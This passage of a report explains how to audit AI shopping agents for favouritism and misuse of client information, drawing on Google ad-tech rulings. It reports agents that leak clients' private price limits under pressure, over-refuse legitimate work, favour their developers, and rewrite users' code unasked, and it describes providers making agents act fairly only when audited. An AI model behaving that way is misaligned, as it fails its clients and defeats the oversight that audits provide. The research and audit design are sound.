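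The law still leaves agents some discretion. If a client allows up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m., the agent may choose a $95 courier over a $75 one because it seems more reliable. The same choice would be disloyal if the agent made it because the courier paid for the business. So a regulator who looks only at the purchase can't tell whether the agent was loyal.

Software does not owe this duty. Riedl and Desai explain that an agency relationship requires the agent to consent to act for the client, and that the financial and even criminal penalties that keep human agents honest have no effect on a program. It is less clear whether the provider, as a company that offers to act for people, owes the duty instead. Courts would probably look at what the provider promised and how much control the client kept. Clients can also legally consent to a conflict of interest, so providers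 may try to get that consent in their terms of service. Consent ought to require that the client knows the important facts, and a shopper would learn very little about a $25 loss from a general statement that "partners may pay us".

If the duty applies, it has an advantage over antitrust law because the client does not have to prove that the provider has market power. Even a small provider that takes secret payments would breach it.

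### How agent providers earn money from sellers

OpenAI's income from sellers comes mostly from advertising. In February 2026, the company began testing ads for US adults on ChatGPT's free plan and low-cost Go plan. According to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and the user's past reactions to ads. Someone who asks for recipes might see an ad for meal kits. OpenAI labels the ads as sponsored and shows them apart from the answer.

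OpenAI's ad business grew quickly and by the end of August was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). In September it opened ads to Amazon's advertisers (Hale, *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal*, 2026). It has also signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic (The Information, *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*). Both companies make software that lets advertisers set budgets and place bids, and PubMatic is suing Google.

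OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in a post that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", according to The Hans India's January report, *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

The system's design gives this promise some support. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that ad selection runs separately from the system that writes replies, so that an advertising fault does not delay an answer. The ad system first turns the conversation into search queries to find possible ads, and a model then nominates candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model reads the conversation, including earlier turns, and runs the ad auctions.

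Separating the systems this way keeps ads from slowing down the answers, but it can't prove that the answers are independent. OpenAI trains and runs both systems, so it could train the model that writes the answers to favour advertisers without connecting the two. There is no public evidence that it has done this.

Outsiders would find it difficult to check whether ChatGPT favours its advertisers. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, explains that OpenAI's system writes the queries that it matches to ads, and that advertisers can't see these queries. OpenAI does not plan to report results for individual prompts. This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents advertisers from looking up the conversations in which their ads appeared to see what ChatGPT recommended. Researchers have started to collect their own data. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa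 (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, used a large-scale analysis to examine who sees the ads, which is a separate question from whether ads change the answers.

Ads and agent purchases are also still mostly separate. The February announcement excluded the $20 Plus plan and the plans above it from advertising, and Dots are available only on those plans. If those rules still hold, people who let OpenAI's agents shop for them do not see its ads.

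That could change when an agent does the shopping. An ad beside an answer can work without changing the answer, because a person may see it and click on it. When an agent compares shops by itself, nobody sees the ad, so a seller would benefit from paying only if the payment changed which shops the agent considered or which product it chose. A promise about "answers" does not clearly cover those choices, and OpenAI should say whether it does.

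Checkout links payments to an agent's choices more directly. In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, and charged merchants a fee on completed purchases. OpenAI said the fee did not influence ChatGPT's product results. But it said that when several merchants sold the same product, their ranking depended partly on whether they had enabled Instant Checkout.

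This factor has an innocent explanation, since buying with one tap is more convenient than opening a new account. It also moved sales towards merchants that paid OpenAI a fee. As in Poirot, the provider's interest and the client's may coincide, so one would need to know how much weight the factor had. A small advantage between shops with the same price is easy to defend as a convenience, but the defence would be much weaker if a shop with Instant Checkout beat one that was $25 cheaper.

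The newer ChatGPT Wallet charges merchants no fee for now. Meta plans to charge sellers a fee, which will give it a direct reason to prefer those that pay, so an audit of Muse should test for favouritism towards paying sellers and towards Facebook Marketplace.

### What AI agents buy when nobody pays them

Agents have biases of their own, which an auditor has to separate from favouritism. The most detailed experiment is in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), which tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock online shop with listings based on Amazon's. The researchers showed the agents eight products in two rows of four and asked them to choose one for a typical person. The product categories included fitness watches, staplers and toothpaste.

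They then made 500 versions of the page in each category, shuffling the products, changing prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly adding tags such as "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or a low-stock warning. Because these changes were random, a product that did better with a tag did so because of the tag.

The models' choices differed considerably. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 percent of the time, while the other two chose it about 25 percent of the time. Some staplers, including the Amazon Basics one, never sold. A large share for one brand is therefore weak evidence that anyone paid for that share.

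A product's position strongly affected whether the agent chose it. All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favoured the first column and Gemini the last two. Estimates for GPT-4.1 imply that, among eight identical products, it would choose the one in the top left corner about 37 percent of the time and the one in the bottom right about 4 percent. If position made no difference, it would choose each one 12.5 percent of the time. Telling the agent to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, and similar biases remained when the agent received a plain list of product data without images.

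The models also made simple mistakes. In one test, the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 percent of the time. When one product's rating was 0.1 higher than the others', Claude Sonnet 4 missed it in 29 percent of runs and GPT-4.1 in 15 percent. Errors were less common with newer models and with larger differences between products, so current agents probably do better. Still, an agent that sometimes overlooks a better offer when nobody has paid it will also do so when somebody has, so a few bad purchases can't show whether payment was the cause.

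The models penalised products with a "Sponsored" tag and rewarded those with an endorsement such as "Overall Pick". This suggests that they did not simply favour products that sellers had paid the shop to promote. It shows little about how an agent treats sellers that pay its own provider, because those payments may not appear on the page. If sponsored placement on a shop's website makes agents less likely to choose a product, sellers also have a reason to move their advertising budgets to deals with the agent's provider.

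Sellers can also gain sales without paying anyone, by improving their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues let a second AI agent rewrite a product's description after seeing competitors' sales data. One rewrite produced a significant gain in 25 percent of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. An auditor who finds that advertisers sell more through an agent should check whether they also write better descriptions.

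Unlike these experiments, *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Steven Lehr, Mary Cipperman and Mahzarin Banaji, 2025) tested whether models prefer their own developers, using about 20,000 queries to four widely used models. In word-association tasks, the models mostly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. The preference also appeared in more practical tasks, such as judging proposals for security software.

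The effect disappeared when the researchers reached the models through programming interfaces, where the models often failed to identify themselves. When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor's, it began to favour the competitor. This is good evidence that the preference depends on what a model has been told about its identity, which providers usually include in the instructions they add to consumer apps. An auditor who tests a model through its programming interface could therefore miss a bias that ordinary clients face in the app.

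An agent can also favour a company it has no tie to. *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested seven models from different developers on programming tasks. The models favoured some companies' online services, for instance Google Cloud over Microsoft Azure, and sometimes rewrote a user's code to use a different service without being asked. Most of these models came from companies other than Google, so ownership is a poor explanation. Their training data may contain more code that uses some services than others.

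### The label-swap audit

An auditor can isolate favouritism from other influences on an agent's choices by giving the agent the same request many times, changing only who owns the product or who pays, and comparing the choices. Researchers test for hiring discrimination in the same way, by sending employers identical applications under different names.

Suppose an agent's provider sells its own phone charger. An auditor could test whether the agent favours that charger as follows.

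1. The auditor builds a page with eight chargers, including the provider's, with realistic prices and ratings.
2. The auditor makes a second version of the page, in which the same charger carries the name of an unrelated company. Its price, rating and description stay the same.
3. The agent gets the same request on both versions, such as "buy me a good charger for my phone", 1,000 times each. The auditor shuffles the positions of the chargers on every run.
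4. The auditor counts how often the agent chooses the charger on each version. The agent only needs to propose a purchase, so the auditor doesn't have to buy anything.

Suppose the agent chooses the charger in 310 of 1,000 runs when it carries the provider's name and in 240 of 1,000 when it doesn't. That is 31 percent against 24 percent, a difference of 7 percentage points. The agent's choices vary from run to run, so some of the difference could be luck. The usual 95 percent interval for a difference between two shares is

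(*p*₁ − *p*₂) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *n* is the number of runs on each version. With 0.31, 0.24 and 1,000, the part after the ± sign is about 0.04, so the interval runs from about 3 to 11 points. Luck is a very unlikely explanation for the whole difference.

With 100 runs on each version, the interval would be about −5 to 19 points, too wide for the auditor to conclude much. The auditor would need about 7,000 runs on each version to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 2 points.

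The 1,000 runs should also cover many different requests, because if all of them ask for a phone charger, the test shows only how the agent chooses phone chargers. Twenty runs of each of 50 requests would be more representative, although the auditor must then calculate the interval across requests, which will usually make it wider.

Ownership is only one of the labels worth swapping.

| What the auditor changes | What a difference suggests |
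|---|---|
| The provider's name, replaced with an unknown company's | The agent prefers the provider's products, or famous names |
| The provider's name, replaced with an equally famous company's | The agent prefers the provider's products in particular |
| Whether the seller pays the provider | Payments influence the agent's choices |
| Nothing | The test itself has a fault |

Comparing the provider with an equally famous company can change the conclusion. Suppose the agent chooses the charger 29 percent of the time when it carries the name of another large technology company. The provider's name would then add only 2 points, with an interval from about −2 to 6. Most of the original 7 points would reflect a preference for well-known brands, which many human shoppers share.

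Payment is harder to swap in a test than a name because an outsider usually can't see or change it. An agent may treat a seller differently because of a field in the provider's database, which editing a web page doesn't change. A regulator can order the provider to rerun a sample of old requests without the payment information. An outsider can check whether the agent's choices change soon after sellers start or stop paying, but this is weaker evidence because a shop that starts to advertise may also cut its prices in the same week.

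### What the audit can miss

A 7-point difference shows that the label changed the agent's choices, but not that anyone at the provider intended this. The preference might come from a deliberate instruction, a payment, or training text that happened to praise the provider. The cause makes little difference to a client who got the worse charger, but a court may care about it and the fix depends on it. Deleting an instruction takes minutes, while removing a preference that came from training may take much longer.

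The audit alone also can't show that clients were worse off. Suppose the 70 extra purchases replaced chargers that were just as good and cost $4 less. The clients in those runs lost $280, or an average of 28 cents across the 1,000 requests. That is a small amount per request, but it comes to $280,000 over a million requests. If the alternatives were no better or cheaper, the provider took sales from rivals but its clients lost nothing. A name can also be informative, for example if the provider offers easier returns on its own products. The auditor should state such terms in both versions of the page, so that the agent can weigh them whichever name appears.

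A test that finds no bias doesn't prove the agent is neutral either, because the agent may have excluded rival offers before comparing any. Under First Look, DFP excluded rivals in this way by never asking the other exchanges for a live bid. An AI agent might treat all eight chargers on a page fairly but visit only shops that pay its provider. An auditor therefore has to check which shops the agent visits as well as what it buys, and include in the test cheaper offers from shops that have no deal with the provider.

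Test results go out of date quickly. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row when Google replaced a preview version with the official release. An auditor should therefore repeat the test after every major update.

A provider could also cheat by making its agent behave impartially only during audits. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test was running. A provider could recognise an audit if, for instance, thousands of identical requests arrive from new accounts with no purchase history, or if the test uses a mock shop that no real customer has ever visited. Auditors can make detection harder by varying the wording of requests, spreading the runs over time and using the accounts of volunteers who already shop with the agent.

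A provider can also pass the audit honestly and move its favouritism elsewhere. It could stop favouring its own chargers but slow down checkout at rival shops, or take payments from sellers and call them technology partnerships. A regulator should therefore ask for a full list of payments from sellers, whatever their label, and choose which sellers to test from that list.

Auditors may have interests of their own. A rival company that pays for an audit could test 20 product categories and publish only the one with the worst result. At the 95 percent confidence level, about one category in 20 will show a statistically significant difference by chance even if the agent is fair. The auditor should publish the list of requests and the counting method before the first run, then report the results for every category.

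## Testing whether a provider uses what its clients reveal

A provider can choose fairly among sellers and still exploit its clients by misusing what they tell it. A shopper who gives an agent a limit of $300 will probably pay more if the seller learns the limit. Websites that sold ad space through Google had a similar problem. To get a good price, they had to give DFP the best bid they had received elsewhere, and DFP passed it to AdX before AdX made its own offer. The industry called AdX's advantage Last Look.

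### Last Look

A website that used header bidding still had to enter the best bid into DFP as a price, and DFP made that price the floor for AdX. AdX could learn little about the competition for a particular space from floors based on past averages, but the header bidding floor was a competitor's actual bid, so AdX could win by offering one cent more.

In the court's example, an advertiser on AdX would pay up to $1.50 per thousand displays, and the best bid from a rival exchange is $1.00. AdX sees the $1.00 and wins at $1.01. If AdX had bid the full $1.50 without seeing the rival's price, the website would have received 49 cents more.

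The 49 cents is the most the website could have lost, because an advertiser that must pay what it bids and can't see competing bids usually offers less than the space is worth to it. If the advertiser had bid $1.25, the website would have lost 24 cents.

Last Look also hurt rivals by leaving them with the less valuable ad spaces. Suppose a rival exchange bids $1.00 on two spaces that look the same to it, but AdX's advertisers know that one is worth $1.50 and the other 80 cents. AdX takes the first at $1.01 and leaves the second, so the rival pays $1.00 for a space worth 80 cents. Rivals that keep winning the worst spaces learn to bid less, which lowers the floor AdX has to beat.

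Judge Brinkema found that publishers had no real choice about revealing their bids, although Google argued that they could opt out. If a publisher had kept its best header bid out of DFP, AdX would have faced a lower floor and could have won the space for less than another exchange had already offered. Publishers therefore had to reveal the bid to protect themselves, which gave AdX the advantage.

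Google also used the bids it saw to adjust AdX's fee from one auction to the next. It dropped Last Look in 2019, when it switched AdX to auctions in which winners pay what they bid. The September 2026 order bans the practice on the open web, and PPC Land reports that Google must also make AdX's live bid data available to rival ad servers.

### Open Bidding and the value of old bids

Google responded to header bidding with Open Bidding, a service that let rival exchanges send live bids to Google's servers. Websites could set it up more easily than header bidding, but Google charged the rival exchanges 5 percent. If a rival offered $1.00, the website received 95 cents, so it had to offer at least $1.07 to beat $1.01 from AdX.

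Google also made the exchanges share their bid data. It could train its bidding software on this data, which gave it an advantage even in auctions where it could not see a live bid. Suppose an advertiser would pay $1.50 for a space, and past data shows that rivals rarely bid more than $1.10 on similar pages. The software can bid $1.15 and will usually win, saving the advertiser 35 cents. An exchange with data only from its own auctions has to guess, and will lose more often or pay more.

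Banning a provider from seeing live bids therefore removes only part of its advantage. A regulator also has to ask what the provider learned from past transactions and which of its products now use that knowledge.

### What the provider of an AI agent can learn

DFP needed the header bid to choose the highest offer, just as a shopping agent needs to know its client's budget. A provider's possession of sensitive information is therefore not evidence of abuse, and a test has to look for a second use that doesn't serve the client. The *Restatement of Agency* similarly bars human agents from using a client's confidential information for their own purposes or someone else's.

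| What the provider learns | How it learns this | How it could use this against the client |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | The client states it | Let a seller ask for a price just below it |
| Urgency | The client mentions a birthday or has connected a calendar | Let a seller withhold a discount |
| Rejected offers | The client turns down $90 and accepts $80 | Estimate the client's limit for the next purchase |
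| A seller's lowest price | The seller gives it to an agent that answers buyers | Undercut the seller with the provider's own product |

Rejected offers may be the most useful of these because they show what a client does rather than what the client says. They also give the provider information that no single shop has. A shop knows that a customer left without buying, but the agent's provider may also know that the customer bought the same shoes elsewhere for $12 less.

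A provider that serves both the buyer and the seller can learn the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. Suppose these limits are $100 and $60 for a used bicycle. Both sides gain from any price in between, and an even split, at $80, leaves each of them $20 better off. A provider that knows the buyer's limit and favours the seller can instead settle at $99, which leaves the seller $39 better off and the buyer $1. The buyer may still be pleased, because the price was below their limit.

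The provider's reason for doing this depends on how it earns money. If it is the seller, it keeps the extra $19. If it charges the seller 5 percent, its fee rises from $4.00 to $4.95, so it earns another 95 cents while the buyer pays $19 more. With that fee, the provider gains if it expects to lose less than 5 cents of future business for each dollar the buyer overpays. It could also favour the buyer and settle at $61, perhaps to attract shoppers while it is still growing.

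A price of $99 does not prove exploitation either, because the seller may have had another buyer offering $95 and would then have refused an even split. Detecting misuse requires comparing clients who told the agent different things but face the same market.

### Do agents reveal their clients' limits?

An agent can also give away its client's information without any decision by the provider. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models that acted for a client while another party pressed them for secrets. In one example, an agent sells a used car for an owner who wants $15,000 and has told it to keep her $12,000 minimum private. When the buyer asks for her lowest price, the agent reveals the $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500 and threatens to leave, and the agent accepts and adds that the owner is "pretty motivated".

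Nine of the models mostly resisted this pressure and still did what their clients asked. Three others refused so much that they often failed their clients. On new scenarios, models in the first group leaked a fact they should have withheld in 18 percent of runs, and the client's private limit in 9 percent. The models that refused too much leaked a fact in only 1 percent of runs, but they wrongly refused a legitimate request in 82 percent. An auditor therefore needs to check that an agent completes ordinary tasks before treating a low leak rate as a sign of a good agent.

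These rates include runs in which the researchers explicitly told the models to be loyal. Adding instructions or training could make a model leak less and refuse more, but neither removed both problems.

An agent can also reveal a limit it never states. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that negotiates a health insurance premium with a private budget of $3,000. The agent makes large concessions early and smaller ones as it approaches the budget. If it offered $2,400, $2,700, $2,850 and then $2,925, each increase would be half the one before it. Continuing the pattern would add another $75 in total, so an insurer could work out the $3,000 budget from four offers.

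Adding randomness to the offers makes it harder, but not impossible, for an opponent to infer the limit. One method cut the accuracy of these inferences by 43 to 50 percent, while about 90 percent of negotiations still ended in a deal.

Clients who don't mention a budget may give away even more. In Alavi and Nozari's *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 played both the buyer and the seller of wireless headphones in 720 conversations. Half of the buyers received a budget between $50 and $500 with strict instructions to keep it secret. The other half received only a description of the customer, such as a graduate student for whom every dollar matters or an audiophile who has spent thousands on home audio equipment. The researchers had assigned each description a spending limit that the buyer never saw. A third copy of the model read each conversation and estimated the most the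 customer would pay.

With the secret budgets, the estimates rose by about 21 cents for each extra dollar in the true limit. With the descriptions, they rose by almost exactly a dollar. Removing every reference to the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations lowered the increase only to 93 cents. The remaining signal came from how the agent shopped, for instance whether it treated a $40 difference between two models as important. Telling the agent to keep a number secret can't prevent this, because the agent was given a description instead of a number.

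The experiment probably overstates how well a seller could estimate a real customer's limit. The researchers decided that the graduate student would pay $50 and the audiophile $500, but real graduate students sometimes buy expensive headphones. The same model also played the buyer and made the estimates, so it probably used the same assumptions about what each kind of customer spends in both roles. The result is better evidence that a seller can infer an agent's description from its behaviour than that a seller can infer what a real person would pay.

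### Can an agent exploit a limit that it knows?

When current models know the other side's limit in a negotiation, they capture less of the gain from a deal than economic theory predicts. The theory predicts that the informed side will capture most of it. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B) each bargain against a copy of itself over ten cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller both named a price and wrote a message. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

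The experiment varied who knew the other side's limit, with 80 negotiations per model in each condition. When only one side knew, that side did worse with every model. Sellers got 28 to 42 percent of the gap between the two limits when only they knew, and buyers got 32 to 37 percent when only they knew. When both knew, they split the gap roughly evenly.

The agents that did not know the other side's limit made bolder opening offers. In about two-thirds of negotiations, they opened with a price beyond that limit, which pulled the final price their way. The agents that knew the limit opened more modestly and conceded more. They also misled the other side about their own limits, but gained little from it.

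This is reassuring for a client whose agent accidentally reveals its budget to an ordinary seller's agent, at least for cheap goods, but it offers much less protection against a provider. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its profit, and it became a stronger and less honest bargainer. A provider with a reason to favour sellers could do the same with its own models. It could also replace bargaining with a rule that sellers' agents never accept less than 95 percent of the buyer's limit, which in the bicycle example would mean a price of at least $95.

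### The planted-budget test

To find out whether a higher spending limit costs the client money, an auditor can make pairs of requests that differ only in the limit. The secret-budget instructions in Alavi and Nozari's experiment are a useful template because they differ only in the dollar figure. The auditor should record the price the client would pay rather than a guess about the client's budget.

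The test only works with products whose prices can vary between customers, such as hotel rooms, used goods or items from shops that make personal offers. Suppose a refurbished camera usually sells for about $120. Two accounts with similar histories ask the agent for the same model in the same condition at the same time, one with a limit of $150 and the other with a limit of $250. Both limits are well above the usual price, so a loyal agent should get about the same price for each account. The auditor repeats this with many products and swaps which account has the higher limit.

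The request must specify the product exactly. If the request is only for "a good camera", a client with $250 to spend may rightly get a better one than a client with less.

Suppose the clients with the higher limit pay $3 more on average across 200 pairs. The 95 percent interval for the average difference is

*D* ± 1.96 × *s*/√*n*,

where *D* is the average difference, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences (a measure of how much they vary from pair to pair) and *n* is the number of pairs. If *s* is $15, the interval runs from about $1 to $5, so the limit probably affected the price. With only 50 pairs, it would run from about −$1 to $7, which is too wide to rule out chance.

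A gap of $3 could have three causes. The agent may bargain less hard when it has more room, the seller may have inferred the limit from the agent's messages or offers, or the provider itself may have used the limit. The auditor can distinguish these causes with two further runs.

- The agent bargains with a test seller that the auditor controls, which lowers its price according to a fixed schedule and ignores the agent's messages. If clients with the higher limit still pay more, the agent is making higher offers or giving up earlier.
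- The auditor sends the agent's messages and offers to the original sellers again, from ordinary accounts that have no connection to the provider. If the gap disappears, the sellers were probably responding to something other than the conversation, which makes the provider the main suspect.

The regulator can use the first result to decide where to look, but not to clear the provider, which may have trained the agent to give in early.

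The test can miss a leak if the provider ignores the stated number and relies on descriptions, which revealed far more than secret budgets did in Alavi and Nozari's experiment. The auditor should therefore also run pairs in which a student and a consultant ask for the same camera. The provider might also save the information for a later purchase, so the auditor should return to the same accounts after a few weeks and give them identical limits.

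The practice is hardest to detect when a provider uses all its clients' spending limits to raise prices for everyone. If its records show that most clients would pay up to $140 for the camera, it could advise sellers to charge $135 instead of $120. Both clients in each pair would then pay $135, and the test would find no difference.

### Comparing final prices

A regulator with access to real orders can look for the same effect without planting anything. For each negotiated sale, it needs the final price, the buyer's limit, and the seller's limit if there is one. The buyer's share of the gain is the buyer's limit minus the price, divided by the gap between the two limits. For the bicycle, that share is 50 percent at $80 and 2.5 percent at $99. The regulator can then compare the average share in sales where the provider serves both sides with the average in sales where another company serves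 the seller.

The test should also check whether prices cluster just below buyers' limits. Last Look would have produced a similar pattern, with many AdX wins one cent above the best header bid.

Price records can falsely suggest misuse or hide it. A shopper who has already seen a camera for $99 may set a limit of $100, so a sale close to the limit would look suspicious even without misuse. Other clients may state a limit above what they would really pay, to give the agent some room, which makes their purchases look like better deals than they were. Comparing providers also assumes that their clients are similar, but people who pick a large marketplace's agent may care less about price. Price comparisons are better for choosing which products and sellers to investigate than for proving a leak.

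### Access logs

An access log records which program or person read a piece of data, and when. A regulator can request the log for a client's limit and check whether any program or person serving sellers read it before the price was final. This could show how a leak happened, which price evidence can't.

A log contains only what the provider chose to record, and copies of the data may sit in systems that keep no log. The information may also appear under another name. AdX received the rival's bid as a price floor, which exchanges ordinarily receive, so a search for "competitor bids" might have found nothing. Similarly, a provider could turn a client's budget into a "price sensitivity" score and give its pricing software only the score. The regulator therefore needs a list of everything the provider calculates from clients' information, and logs for those values too.

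Messages between agents are also worth checking, but searching them for the stated limit would find only the most obvious leaks. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents in negotiations, does not score leaks through paraphrases or the pattern of concessions, so it treats its measure of the harm from disclosure as a lower bound. Such a search would not flag the insurance buyer's four offers, because none of them contains the figure $3,000.

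### Checking training and pricing teams

Open Bidding gave Google an advantage that came from millions of past bids, and a regulator can't detect that kind of advantage from logs of individual purchases. The regulator has to trace where the data goes after the sale. It can ask which datasets contain clients' budgets and rejected offers, which models the provider trained on them and which products use those models. It can also interview the staff who set commissions or advise sellers on prices, and ask what reports they receive.

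Training on clients' data often benefits them. An agent that has learned which first offers sellers accept will get better deals, much as Google's software could save an advertiser 35 cents. A test should therefore check whether a model that serves sellers or the provider's own shop has learned from buyers' information.

To test whether a provider uses buyers' information against them, a regulator can order it to train two versions of its pricing model, one with buyers' limits and rejected offers and one without. If the first version recommends higher prices for the same products, the buyers' information is raising the recommended prices. If the recommendations are the same, those fields make little difference, but the model may still infer what buyers are willing to pay from other data, such as their purchase histories.

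An outsider can't order this, but can try planting data on a larger scale. Test accounts could state unusually high limits for an obscure product in one city and normal limits in another, and the auditor could check whether sellers in the first city raise their prices. A few hundred accounts may be too few to affect a model trained on millions of clients, so finding no change would be weak evidence that the provider keeps the data separate.

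A provider may have stopped using buyers' data last month but still set prices with a model trained on such data the year before. Deleting the original records would not change the model, so the regulator should ask when the provider trained each model as well as what data it collects today.

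## Testing for manipulated auctions, rankings and fees

Last Look let AdX see its rivals' bids, and Google also used those bids to set its fee. Google called this practice sell-side dynamic revenue share. AdX took a smaller share of the website's revenue than usual when a rival had bid high and a larger share when competition was weak, while keeping the average near the 20 percent that websites expected to pay.

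Suppose AdX receives a bid of $1.20 per thousand displays on each of two ad spaces. A rival exchange offers the website $1.00 for the first space, after deducting its own fee, and nobody else bids on the second.

| | Flat fee of 20% | Dynamic revenue share |
|---|---|---|
| First space | AdX offers $0.96 and loses; the rival pays $1.00 | AdX takes 15%, pays $1.02 and wins |
| Second space | AdX pays $0.96 | AdX takes 25% and pays $0.90 |
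| Website's total | $1.96 | $1.92 |
| AdX's total | $0.24 | $0.48 |

The website gains 2 cents on the first ad space and loses 6 cents on the second. AdX doubles its income, and the rival sells nothing. A website that checks its average fee still finds 20 percent.

Cutting a fee to win business is normal competition. If AdX had taken 15 percent on the first space and 20 percent on the second, the website would have earned $1.98, more than with the flat fee. The fee increase on the second space harmed the website, and AdX could impose it because the website had no other live bid. Rival exchanges couldn't easily copy the scheme because they couldn't see when a lower fee would win the auction.

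Judge Brinkema found that the practice helped protect Google's monopolies. In October 2025 Judge Kevin Castel, who hears damages suits against Google in New York, held that Google can't dispute her finding in those suits. Search Engine Roundtable's *Judge Rules in Google Ad Tech Monopoly* lists the four practices his ruling covers as First Look, Last Look, dynamic revenue share and the Unified Pricing Rules. The companies suing still have to prove that the practices harmed them, and by how much.

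### The Unified Pricing Rules

A website could limit the damage by setting a price floor. A floor of 95 cents on the second space would have stopped AdX from taking 25 percent, because that left the website only 90 cents. Until 2019, websites that used DFP could also set a higher floor for AdX than for other exchanges.

Websites could counter Last Look by setting a separate, higher price floor for AdX. Suppose a website has two ad spaces. A rival exchange offers $1.00 for each, and an AdX advertiser would pay $1.50 for the first, but no AdX advertiser wants the second. With a floor of $1.20 for AdX and $1.00 for everyone else, the website earns $1.20 on the first space and $1.00 on the second. In 2019, Google's Unified Pricing Rules barred websites from setting higher floors for AdX than for its rivals. If the website now sets a $1.00 floor for everyone, AdX wins the first space at $1.01.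 If it sets a $1.20 floor for everyone, it has to reject the rival's bids, and the second space goes unsold.

Some websites also set higher floors to depend less on Google, or because they thought AdX ads were of lower quality and wanted more money to show them.

Google argued that common floors made auctions simpler and fairer. An advertiser can often bid for the same space through several exchanges, and with separate floors it might face a minimum of $1.20 on one exchange and $1.00 on another. Google dropped Last Look that same year, which removed one of publishers' reasons for setting higher floors for AdX. Their other reasons remained, and Google could have made common floors optional.

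Judge Brinkema ruled against Google. The rules took away a tool that websites valued and made it easier for AdX to win, and Google could impose them over its customers' objections because leaving DFP was hard. Google offered to drop the rules in its first remedy proposal (Google, 2025). A proposed judgment from September 2025 would require Google to "deprecate and not reimplement" them for open-web display advertising (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025).

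The rules applied the same restriction to every exchange, but they mainly helped AdX, because websites had been charging AdX more than other exchanges. A regulator assessing a neutral-looking rule should therefore find out who used the freedom it removes, and against whom.

An equivalent rule for AI agents would stop shops from charging one agent's clients more than another's. Suppose a shop wants $100 for a jacket after commission. If one agent takes 5 percent, the shop has to charge that agent's clients about $105. If the agent's provider bars the shop from charging them more than other customers, the shop has to absorb the commission or charge everyone about $105, including people whose agent takes a lower commission.

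### Project Bernanke

Texas and other states accuse Google of a third kind of manipulation, in which AdWords changed the bids themselves. Google internally called the programme Project Bernanke. Judge Brinkema did not base her ruling on it, and no court has found it unlawful.

AdX was still running second-price auctions at the time. A simplified version of the alleged scheme, ignoring fees, works as follows.

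1. Two AdWords advertisers bid $10 and $8 for an ad space, and a buyer who uses another tool bids $5. Under the second-price rule, the website should get $8.
2. AdWords passes on the $10 bid and holds back the $8 bid. AdX now sees $10 and $5, so the website gets $5.
3. AdWords still charges its advertiser $8 and puts the extra $3 into a pool.
4. In a later auction, the best AdWords bid is $10 and an outside buyer bids $12. AdWords raises its own bid above $12 and wins. It pays the website $12, charges its advertiser $10 and takes the missing $2 from the pool.

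Without the scheme, the website would have earned $8 on the first space and $10 on the second, or $18. With it, the website earns $17, and the remaining $1 stays in the pool. If Google spends the whole pool on later bids, websites may lose nothing in total. The outside buyer still loses a space for which it offered more than anyone else, and over time AdX appears to have the best bids.

According to the states, Google either kept the difference or used it to win later auctions, as AdExchanger's *More Details Revealed on Project Bernanke and Jedi Blue* explains. It did this only on AdX, where it could see all the bids. MediaPost reported from the court filings that the programme made $230 million in 2013. Techdirt's *States' 3rd Amended Antitrust Complaint Against Google Looks A Lot More Damning* (2022) explains that the states also accuse Google of misrepresenting what kind of auction it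 ran. In the example, the website believes it is in a second-price auction but gets the third-highest bid.

Google acknowledged in court papers that it did not disclose the details to publishers. ITPro's *Google secretly gamed its own ad system, lawsuit claims* reports that Google denied having an unfair advantage and compared the data it used to the data other buying tools keep. Judge Brinkema excused Poirot because a buying tool is entitled to bid cleverly for its advertisers. But a tool that worked only for its advertisers would have charged the first advertiser $5 instead of $8.

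### Where the Bernanke cases stand

In 2022 Judge Castel let the states' monopolisation claim proceed and counted Bernanke among the conduct that could support it, according to Law Street Media's *State AGs Prevail with Preliminary Antitrust Ruling in Digital Advertising Case*. At that stage a judge assumes the accusations are true, so the ruling is weak evidence that they are.

The case later moved to a federal court in Texas. In June 2025 Judge Sean Jordan ruled that a jury would hear a dozen states' antitrust claims and 15 states' claims of deceptive trade practices (Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims* (2025)). A month later he postponed the trial until the Virginia court enters its final judgment (Berg's *Google Gets AGs' Ad Tech Trial Delayed In Texas* (2025)). The states are seeking more than $100 billion in penalties (iTiger's *US judge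 delays Texas antitrust trial over Google digital ads*).

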